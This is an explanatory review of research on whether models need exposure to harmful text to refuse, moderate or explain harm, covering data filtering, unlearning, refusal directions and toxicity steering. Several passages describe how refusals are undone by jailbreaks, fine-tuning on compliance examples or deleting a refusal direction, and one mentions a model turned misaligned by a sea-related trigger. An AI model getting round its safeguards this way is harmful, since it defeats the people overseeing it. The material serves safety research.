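# Does Safe AI Behavior Require Knowledge of Harmful Content?

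## What are the two arguments?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the longer and more expensive stage, an optimization procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text, most of it copied from the web. The weights tend to end up encoding whatever helps predict that text, without anyone putting it there by hand. This includes grammar, chemistry and cake recipes, but also insults, conspiracy theories and the stock phrases of fraudulent email, because the web is full of those too. In post-training, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples and ratings, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests.

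Declining is a learned habit like the others, and researchers call it trained refusal. It reveals very little about what the weights contain. An assistant asked to help empty a stranger's bank account will probably refuse in much the same words whether its weights hold a complete method or nothing at all. People have found many ways to get past refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what post-training taught it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also tamper with the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it (training it a little more on new examples) until it stops refusing.

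Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text from the corpus before training starts, so the model never sees it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked every document against a list of specialist biology terms, and one version of their filter sent documents with two or more hits to a small classifier that weighed the context. More than nine in ten pretraining documents passed on the word list alone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens, since an otherwise harmless page can contain one dangerous sentence. They also cite a 2019 result that is awkward for filtering. Radford and others had trained the language model GPT-2 on English pages with occasional French phrases, and the model learned some basic French from them.

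Most large developers use some data filtering and a lot of refusal training. Researchers disagree about whether filtering makes models worse at refusing. Some argue that a model must learn what toxicity, manipulation and abuse look like before it can refuse them, moderate them or explain what is wrong with them. Others argue that the safest model is one that never learned the dangerous material, because people can undo refusal training.

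### What "knowing" harmful content can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "know". For example, a scammer might text someone that a parcel is on hold and include a link to pay a $2.99 fee by midnight. There is no parcel, and the linked page is there to collect card numbers.

A model might know this message in the sense that it can recognize it, correctly labeling both the scam and a courier's real notice. It might be able to explain to a worried customer why the message sets a deadline and why the fee is so small, which is because few people question three dollars. It might be disposed to write that way, so that when asked for an ordinary delivery notice, it writes one full of false urgency. And it might have the facts needed to run the fraud, such as how to send messages under a courier's name and how to turn stolen card numbers into money.

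A system can have some of these without the others. An email spam filter recognizes scams but can't explain them. A fluent imitator of scam messages may not know how to move the money. Disposition also differs from ability. A model that writes a sample scam only when a bank wants one for staff training has the ability but not the disposition. The technical literature calls this kind of disposition a "propensity". "Style-like behavior" is a plainer name, because toxicity, or eagerness to comply with any request, doesn't require precise facts. Running the fraud does, so it depends on capability-like knowledge, meaning facts and procedures that a model can get only from a small part of its training text.

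In a language model, though, recognizing a scam and being able to write one are more closely linked than in a spam filter, because the model learns both through the same training. As it gets better at predicting the next word of scam messages, it also gets better at producing them.

### The case for exposure

The argument that a safe model needs to have read harmful text runs roughly like this:

1. To avoid a harmful thing, or refuse it, or flag it, a model must tell it apart from the harmless things that resemble it.
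2. Telling two things apart takes an internal representation, meaning some pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) that differs between them.
3. Models get such representations from examples, and nearly all of their examples come in pretraining.
4. Post-training can redirect a representation that the model already has, say by linking it to a refusal, but it can hardly create one.
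5. So a developer who filters harmful text out of pretraining makes the model harder to control on exactly that subject.

It is hard to dispute that a model must be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones if it is supposed to refuse selectively. A model that refused to help with every delivery notice would never assist a parcel scammer, but no courier would use it. A model could also refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, which takes much less discrimination, and this option matters for specialist fields. The argument depends more on its premises about examples and the limits of post-training, which are open to doubt.

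Rathi and Radford cite a blog post, Wu (2021), *Filtering vs finetuning*, for the intuition behind this case. Wu asked how one might build an anti-racist language model. If a developer deletes the racist documents, a user can still ask the model for an essay defending a racist thesis, and the answer depends on how the model generalizes from other essays it has read and from statements that resemble the thesis. Wu preferred to keep the racist text, use pretraining to teach knowledge and fine-tuning to teach behavior, and train the model to argue against the thesis. Wu compared this, as "a very imperfect analogy", to raising an anti-racist child by teaching the child about racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering them. Wu also disclosed that fine-tuning was part of the job, and claimed no strong opinion about what developers should do right away.

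The post gives the premises less support than one might expect. Wu's main complaint was that filtering sidesteps the question of which behavior the developer wants. Wu also predicted that filtering would become less effective, since better models would infer the intent behind a racist essay even if nothing similar appeared in their pretraining data. That prediction weakens the premise about examples, because a model that can work out from related material how to write a racist essay can presumably also work out how to recognize one. Filtering would then be a poor protection, but it would also impair recognition less than the case for exposure assumes. Wu also expected fine-tuning to need less data as models improved, which weakens the premise that post-training can hardly create a representation.

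Both premises are better read as claims of degree, about how many examples a model needs and how close to the harm those examples must be. Experiments with toxic pretraining text give some support to the case for exposure. Rathi and Radford treat that case as an intuition to test, and report that it failed for medical knowledge.

### The case for ignorance

The opposing argument, in the same form:

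1. A determined person will get past a trained refusal, by a jailbreak or by tampering.
2. Once past it, that person can draw on whatever the weights hold.
3. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.
4. Nobody can elicit from a model what it never learned.
5. So where the knowledge itself is the danger, the safest model is one whose training text never contained it.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, argues in the blog post for its 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance* that a model with no idea how to build a bomb, for example, is of little use to a bomber even if it never refuses a question. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or recall them. A company that keeps its weights private has more defenses, such as safety classifiers, which are separate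 models that label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Rathi and Radford count classifiers among the defenses that people have bypassed with jailbreaks that require few resources.

The premise that nobody can elicit what a model never learned is too strong, because a user can paste the missing information into the prompt or train the model on it. EleutherAI claims only that filtered models resist tampering, and does not expect them to withstand unlimited amounts of good training data. Ignorance increases the data or compute an attacker needs to bring the model to where it would have been without the safeguard. That could be enough to stop a scammer with a laptop, but might not stop a well-funded laboratory. It is also hard to be sure that a model is ignorant, because it could assemble some dangerous knowledge from documents that are each harmless, much as GPT-2 assembled its French.

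Stephen Casper, co-first author of the 2025 paper, had made the general case two years earlier on LessWrong, a web forum where much early discussion of AI safety takes place. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Casper, 2023) proposed that models in high-stakes settings should know only what their intended application requires. An image generator, for instance, does not need to be able to make fake pornography of real people to be good at everything else. One reason for the proposal was that developers cannot test for a failure nobody has imagined, but a model that lacks the relevant ability may be unable to fail that way.

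Casper's post originally divided what one might remove into facts, such as the steps for making a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty or manipulation. Thomas Kwa objected in a comment that programming skill is neither a list of facts nor a tendency, yet seems removable. The post now includes skills as another category.

In this scheme, the facts of the parcel scam are the means of running the fraud, and the tendency is the habit of writing in its style. The scheme leaves out the ability to recognize the scam and explain it, and several replies addressed that omission. In one, a user who appears to be RogerDearnaley asked that a model lose the tendency to manipulate without losing its understanding of manipulation or its ability to notice when a human is attempting it. In another, a user who appears to be MiguelDev wrote that a model taught only harmless information would "become a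 rabbit, incapable of protecting itself from all sorts of predators".

MiguelDev also offered a test. GPT-2 XL had learned to repeat a shutdown instruction better than GPT-Neo, and MiguelDev attributed this to the greater share of harmful text in GPT-2's training data. The evidence is thin because the two models had different corpora and developers, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful text. The rabbit argument remains a fair objection to keeping a model from ever encountering deception in any form. It is a much weaker objection to removing the facts, because a model can recognize the parcel scam without knowing how the money leaves the country.

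Much of the conflict between the two arguments comes from using "knowing" in different senses. The case for exposure is about recognizing and explaining harmful content, while the case for ignorance is about facts that an attacker would want. A developer could accept both. Disposition is harder to deal with, because the text that teaches a model to recognize a way of behaving also teaches it to behave that way. O'Brien and colleagues drew roughly this distinction in 2025 when they suggested that filtering is better suited to knowledge than to propensities.

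### The finding both sides start from

Both arguments depend on the claim that fine-tuning hides a mechanism inside a model without removing it. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 made this claim precise. They studied small models and are now dated, but both sides still reason from their findings.

To study models whose abilities they knew exactly, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built their own in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they compiled a short program into a transformer, the kind of network that underlies today's language models. The program counted how often one letter, say *a*, occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count *b*, using strings where the count of *b* always differed from the count of *a* by a fixed amount *q*. The network could solve this by learning to count *b*, or by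 still counting *a* and adding *q* at the end, and fine-tuning favored small adjustments of the second kind. The fine-tuned network then computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the original capability and *g* is a minimal transformation of its result, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

The wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons. When the researchers pruned these, the network could perform its old task again. A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could still recover the old answers. When a capability seemed to have vanished entirely, a few steps of further training on the original kind of data restored it. Language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, behaved similarly. Jain and colleagues warned that a developer might accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper while fine-tuning it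 for an unrelated purpose.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same thing in an actual language model, GPT2-medium, with toxic language as the behavior. Their analysis rests on a way of writing what one block of the network adds to the model's running state *x* as it reads:

MLP(*x*) = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … , with *m*ᵢ = σ(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

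Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely and others less likely. The coefficient *m*ᵢ scales this effect and depends on how well the current state matches a "key" vector *k*ᵢ (σ is a simple nonlinear function). GPT2-medium has 4,096 pairs of *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ in each of its 24 layers.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified unseen comments with 94 percent accuracy. They then found that the *v* vectors in the network closest to the probe's direction promoted insults and obscenities. When they subtracted the probe's direction while the model was writing, its toxicity score, measured by an automated tool, fell from 0.453 to 0.245. So in this model, a direction that the probe used to recognize toxic text also helped the model produce it.

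Lee and colleagues then post-trained the model with direct preference optimization, a method that takes pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Each pair contained a harmless continuation, which was preferred, and a toxic one. The toxicity score fell to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke the worst output, and general fluency declined slightly. The weights barely changed, and the toxic vectors stayed practically the same. The coefficients *m* dropped because many tiny changes across the layers added up to a shift in *x* that kept it away from the keys that activate the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues describe the capabilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they found them easy to reactivate.

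Someone who favors exposure can point out that the model avoided toxicity because it had a clearly marked region to avoid. Someone who favors ignorance will point out that the vectors are still intact and available to anyone who wants them. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with the wrapper passage from Jain and colleagues.

Later work has mostly strengthened the claim that what a model has learned is hard to remove. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, and Rathi and Radford cite several studies, the latest from 2026, in which current methods failed after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describes a way to check whether information has been removed or only hidden. The tester retrains the model on some of a set of independent facts it should have lost, then tests it on the rest.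 Because the facts are independent, the model can't infer the rest from the ones it relearned, so if its accuracy on the rest rises, they were still in the weights.

Something similar happens with dispositions. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Evans trained on a mix of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. The model generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food.

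None of this establishes the premise that post-training can hardly create a representation. Lee and colleagues studied a model that had been trained on toxic text, and the networks in the counting experiment could count before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning's reuse of existing mechanisms is weak evidence about what it would do without them. Finding out would require training two models from scratch, one with the harmful text and one without it, and then trying to train both to refuse.

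## What must a model know to refuse, moderate or explain a harm?

Comparing a model trained with harmful text to one trained without it is only useful if the tests match the job, and refusing, moderating and explaining are different jobs. In the parcel scam, a chatbot asked to write the message must decide whether to help. A phone company's filter must decide whether a message is the scam or a courier's real notice. An assistant whose user forwards the message and asks whether it is genuine must give reasons. None of these systems needs to be disposed to write scams or to know how to turn stolen card numbers into money. They differ in how precisely they must recognize the scam and how much else they must know.

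### Refusal

Refusal requires the least knowledge, because people who want help with something harmful usually have to describe it. If someone asks for a text message that tricks people into paying a fake delivery fee, the word "tricks" reveals the purpose, and a model can decline without knowing what a convincing scam looks like. Refusing is harder when the person hides the purpose, for example by claiming to work in a bank's training department. Even then, the model only has to recognize a suspicious request, which is easier than recognizing a well-made scam.

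Chat models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Software wraps every request in a template whose last few tokens mark where the user's text ends and the answer should begin. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so they examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, activations for the accepted harmful requests were mostly close to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they were close to those for other accepted requests. Activations for the refused harmless requests were close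 to those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and to those for other refused requests at the end of the template.

Zhao and colleagues then computed two directions from average activations (μ):

*v*(harm) = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), at the last token of the request

*v*(refuse) = μ(refused) − μ(accepted), at the last token of the template

On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Adding either direction to Llama 3's activations for harmless requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might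 begin. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

This separation helps explain why refusals are so easy to tamper with. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. The signal can also be used to detect harmful requests. It caught 75 percent of those that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 17.8 percent. It did worse than Llama Guard on jailbreaks that put the request inside a prepared template, catching 53.5 percent compared with 91.4 percent.

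Later work has repeated the basic finding. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, extends the finding to GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The steering result has held up less well. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the harm direction flipped 23 percent of answers in an initial test, but none in a stricter test that used a random direction as a control.

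A signal of this kind may also not track harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On malicious prompts from two other datasets, it was at most 44 percent and sometimes below 1 percent. The researchers then made malicious prompts harmless while keeping their phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The classifiers still classified most of these as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless questions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent.

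Results like these make it hard to trust any claim based only on how well a classifier separates two familiar datasets. Zhao and colleagues partly address this problem, because their detector cleared 78 to 100 percent of the harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. Many such prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill" the lights, and a detector that reacted only to vocabulary would wrongly flag them. The models probably represent something about harm, mixed with a good deal of information about surface phrasing.

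### Where the signal comes from

The case for exposure rests on the claim that models learn to recognize harm in pretraining and that post-training can only redirect what they learned. Several studies support part of this claim. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that simple classifiers could separate malicious from normal inputs about as well in models without safety training as in models with it, though Wang and colleagues' warning about phrasing applies here too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven pretrained models with their post-trained versions and concluded that post-training rewires moral distinctions the models already make.

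Reblitz-Richardson could follow the process more closely in OLMo-3, because its developer publishes copies of the model from different stages of training. He built a set of "moral" directions from collections of moral stories, fables and ethical judgments. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, these directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their final pretrained form, rising to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change them. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, so it formed mostly during post-training. Deleting it took OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero and hardly affected its moral judgments. In Llama, a similar deletion lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, so refusal and moral judgment are not as separate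 in every model.

These findings fit the idea that post-training attaches refusal to something the model has already learned, but they are weaker evidence that the model had to learn it from harmful text. The models in these studies had ordinary pretraining, and none was compared with a matched model trained without the toxic material. The moral directions came from fables and stories about right and wrong, which a toxicity filter would mostly leave in place. In OLMo-3, about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside those directions, so their early appearance doesn't show when the model learned the signal that refusal depends on. A model might learn that signal from threats and insults, or from court reports and advice columns.

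### Moderation

A moderator also has to recognize harm, but in the harmful text itself, which rarely comes with a description of its purpose. The same slur can be an attack, a quotation in a complaint about an attack, or a greeting between friends. People can express contempt for a group politely, and an adult who is grooming a child may sound kind.

The examples a moderator lacks are often harmless ones. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) reexamine the results of HateCheck, a public set of test sentences from 2021 in which hateful and harmless cases share the same words. Four older systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but classified only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless reclaimed slurs correctly. Sabadin and colleagues' explanation is that the systems had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but very little friendly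 use of slurs.

They also tested five open systems, from a simple word list to two recent families of safety classifiers, in eleven languages. One set of sentences expressed hatred without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The other resembled hate speech but was harmless, for instance because the writer quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. In English, a classifier called PolyGuard missed under 1 percent of the implicit hatred but flagged 61 percent of the harmless sentences. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, missed 9 percent and flagged 26 percent. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English, while individual native speakers scored 0.99. Both classifiers scored close to 0.5 in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since their developers built them to judge requests to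 chatbots. The researchers also have a stake in the subject, as two of them work for a company that builds safety systems.

Reclaimed slurs are harder still. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave four general-purpose models and four moderation systems 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labeled by at least five members of the relevant community. They measured how well each system agreed with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word nearly every score was negative. WildGuard, a classifier for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The general-purpose models had presumably been trained on far more ordinary community speech than a narrow classifier. Chance and Chang expected this to help,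 but they found no consistent advantage. Most of the systems they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Knowing the vocabulary of grooming is not enough to recognize it. Sabadin and colleagues imagine an unknown adult sending a 13-year-old the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", and an older sibling sending the same message while planning a surprise present. To tell the two apart, a moderator has to know who is writing to whom, what came before, and that groomers use secrecy to isolate children. A guide for teachers could explain that tactic without reproducing any groomer's chat logs. It is largely unknown whether current systems have this knowledge, because Sabadin and colleagues could find no public test set with such pairs of messages for grooming, coercion or scams.

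### Can a written policy replace examples?

If a model can follow instructions, a developer might write down what counts as a violation instead of having the model learn it from thousands of examples. Many moderation systems now work this way. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model reads an instruction, the policy and the content, then estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The operator chooses how high that probability must be before the system acts. When the rules change, the operator can edit the policy without retraining the model.

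A good policy helps a model moderate. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) presents an agent that drafts detailed policies from web searches. With these policies in the prompt, two small models moderated better than with bare category definitions or a handful of labeled examples. *Case as Judge* (2026) instead supplies examples from an external library of decided cases, which operators update as their rules change. In both designs, the model gets part of what it needs to know from outside its weights.

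Definitions worked less well on reclaimed slurs. When Chance and Chang added explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, accuracy improved for four systems and declined for two. Part of the improvement came from greater leniency overall. They told ShieldGemma, a Google classifier that applies a written policy, that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

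A policy is also of limited use when the harm is only implied. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes a test of gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an open OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. The researchers gave it instructions for a household robot. In one, the speaker says that the cat sits on the stovetop every evening and that the heated surface will burn her paws, then tells the robot to turn on the stove. The model flagged no instruction of this kind in any run. Across three levels of implied harm, it missed 69 percent of instructions under one policy and 74 percent under another. The setup may explain some of these misses, because the researchers used an extremely strict threshold and modeled the policies on the categories of two chatbot classifiers, which are poorly suited to household dangers like this one. Still, the instruction stated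 the danger outright, and the model only had to connect it to the command.

These studies don't show that a policy can replace what a model learned in pretraining, because the models had already been trained on an ordinary corpus. A rule against demeaning people is only useful to a reader who can tell when a sentence is demeaning. Researchers could measure how much of that ability a policy can supply by giving the same policy to two models, one of them trained without any abusive text.

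### Explanation

An assistant that explains a harm needs to know its causes and consequences. To explain the parcel message, it has to know how the deadline and the small fee influence people. To explain why badly canned beans can kill, it has to know that certain bacteria grow in sealed jars without air and that their toxin can paralyze the muscles used for breathing. Neither explanation requires knowing how to cause the harm on purpose. But some explanations do include such knowledge. A warning not to mix two cleaning products, because together they give off a poisonous gas, names the ingredients for making that gas.

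There is little direct evidence about how well models explain harms, as opposed to detecting them. Chance and Chang asked models to justify their decisions about slurs and compared the wording of the justifications. When the prompt included no definitions, the justifications had some connection to the case, mentioning affection and playfulness for the b-word and LGBTQ identity for the f-word. For reclaimed uses of the n-word, the models referred vaguely to communities and empowerment without naming the community. Chance and Chang conclude that the models have a richer vocabulary for how a slur harms its target than for how a community uses it.

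When the prompt included definitions, the explanations became more uniform and less informative. Words from the definitions dominated them, whichever label the model had chosen. "Reclamatory" even became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Different models also gave very similar explanations for opposite verdicts. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the particular harm. To produce better explanations, models probably need more text in which people describe what such words have meant to them and what effect the words had.

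### Text that does harm and text about harm

The parcel message does harm, at least when someone sends it to a victim. Other texts are about harm, such as a newspaper's report on the scam, a bank's warning page, a victim's account of losing money, a reply that condemns a racist post, or a clinic's advice on overdoses. Moderators and explainers need a lot of text about harm because it connects harmful words and acts to their purposes and effects. It also tends to share vocabulary with text that does harm, so a filter can easily remove it by accident.

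*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three safety classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two were trained classifiers. Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the safety classifiers flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). They also wanted to keep political viewpoints (54) and first-person testimony (16). One filter had flagged a description of how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it.

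The annotators behind those percentages were two linguistics students, who agreed with each other on 85 percent of the sentences. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the percentages don't estimate how much of what a filter normally catches is harmless. But they show that the filters regularly catch material that a reader would see good reasons to keep.

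Filters also remove sentences about some groups at higher rates than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual terms caught 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 30 percent of the sentences mentioning women and 19 percent of those mentioning men. Stranisci and colleagues call this a form of erasure. The rates alone can't prove that the filters were wrong, since sentences about some groups may more often come from pornography. But a word list would also remove a transgender person's account of their own life if the account contained a listed word.

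*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) benchmarked seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web documents each, counting how many mentions of real people the filters removed. One filter, a list of sexual terms, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Some of this difference reflects the list's purpose of removing sexual content, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. The slur list removed less, but its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it would delete histories of slavery along with abuse.

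Quality filters are no substitute for filters that target harmful text. One that favored pages resembling Wikipedia discarded about 15 percent of the material but kept around nine in ten of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less interested in filtering harmful text from pretraining data and vaguer about how they do it. Outsiders can seldom tell which kinds of text are missing from a recent model's training data.

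The filters in both studies are cruder than the two-stage biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, but they still complicate any experiment on toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic documents made models worse at classifying toxicity. The models may have got worse because they saw fewer attacks, or because they saw less testimony, reporting and argument about attacks. The case for exposure depends on the first explanation being right. If the second is right, a developer could remove much of the abuse and keep the commentary, although commentary that quotes the abuse would still teach a model some of its wording.

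The distinction is much less useful for specialist knowledge. A paper on how a virus became more transmissible is text about harm, written by people trying to prevent it, but an attacker might learn more from the paper than from any threat.

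## Does learning toxic text make a model easier to control?

If the case for exposure is right, a model trained on abusive text should end up behaving better than one trained without it, even if it starts out worse, as long as developers put equal effort into making both behave well. Toxicity is convenient for testing this because toxic text is plentiful, automated tools can score it, and researchers don't have to handle material as dangerous as virology.

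### What toxicity filters cost

An early study covers this test up to the point where the developer tries to make the models behave. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing one thing about the pretraining text at a time. For some models, they varied how strictly they filtered out toxic documents. They scored each document with Perspective, a tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic (profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group), and deleted every document scoring above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.3, removed 39 percent of C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

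The model trained on the remaining pages scored an average of 52 percent lower than the unfiltered model on three tests of toxic output. It also scored an average of 5 percent lower at identifying toxic text. The identification gap remained even though Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labeled examples before testing it. Most of the loss came from DynaHate, a test set designed to be difficult for classifiers. On its fourth round, the score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2. A milder threshold of 0.7, which deleted 14 percent of C4, reduced toxic output scores by 24 percent and identification scores by less than 2 percent.

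Training on less text doesn't seem to explain the loss in toxicity identification. Less text might make a model worse at everything, and the strictly filtered models did get slightly worse at answering unrelated questions. But a filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books deleted more than half of C4 and still improved identification slightly. When Longpre and colleagues deleted the least toxic 8 percent of C4, identification improved by 1.4 percent and toxic output rose by 15.6 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, and Perspective scores were used both to select the documents and to measure the toxicity of the output, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

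Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining, since other methods could reduce toxic output later. They didn't test whether those methods work better on a model trained on toxic text.

### Why a rare concept could be hard to steer

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning toxic text makes a model easier to control. They started from Lee and colleagues' finding that preference training bypasses a model's toxic vectors without removing them. They reasoned that if post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, strengthening that knowledge might give the model a better grasp of what to avoid.

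Their explanation of how this might help depends on a concept called entanglement. Neural networks seem to represent many concepts, or features, as directions in the space of their activations. There are usually more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some of them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

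*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is a vector of length 1, so the product is the cosine similarity of the two directions. The formula uses the absolute value because features pointing in exactly opposite directions are just as entangled as features pointing in the same direction.

Entanglement matters for steering, which shifts a model's activations along a direction while it generates text. To steer a model away from toxicity, a developer subtracts α times the toxicity direction. This also changes the amount of every other feature *j* by −α(*v*ₜₒₓ · *v*ⱼ). If the toxicity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for religion, removing one unit of toxicity would also remove 0.8 units of religion. The model would insult people less, but it might also give incoherent answers to questions about Ramadan.

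Li and colleagues expected rare concepts to have this problem more often, because a network might represent them along directions it already uses for common ones. They tested this with a toy transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell toward the others' average of about 0.8.

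The toy model has only four dimensions, though, which forces its features to be entangled. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 for the toy model. The language models that Li and colleagues later trained have 1,024 dimensions, for which this minimum is at most about 0.03, however many features there are. A real language model therefore has far more room to keep a rare concept separate, but the toy experiment does not show whether it does.

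### Adding 4chan to the training text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion weights on C4 and varying amounts of text from /pol/, a discussion board on the anonymous forum 4chan. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes /pol/ as notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts. The researchers kept the amount of C4 constant at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture. Because /pol/ contains much more abuse than commentary on abuse, the experiment also bears on whether models need to see abuse itself.

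Models trained on more 4chan text were better at labeling ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25 percent 4chan text than with none, but more heads had highly accurate probes. These heads matter most because the researchers steered only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

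They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so an increase means that steering has damaged the model's general ability. These are the results for the clean model and the model trained with 10 percent 4chan text:

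| Steering | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering increased the loss of both models by 0.03, but it lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by only 5 points and the 4chan model's by 33. About 10% 4chan text worked best. With more 4chan text, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

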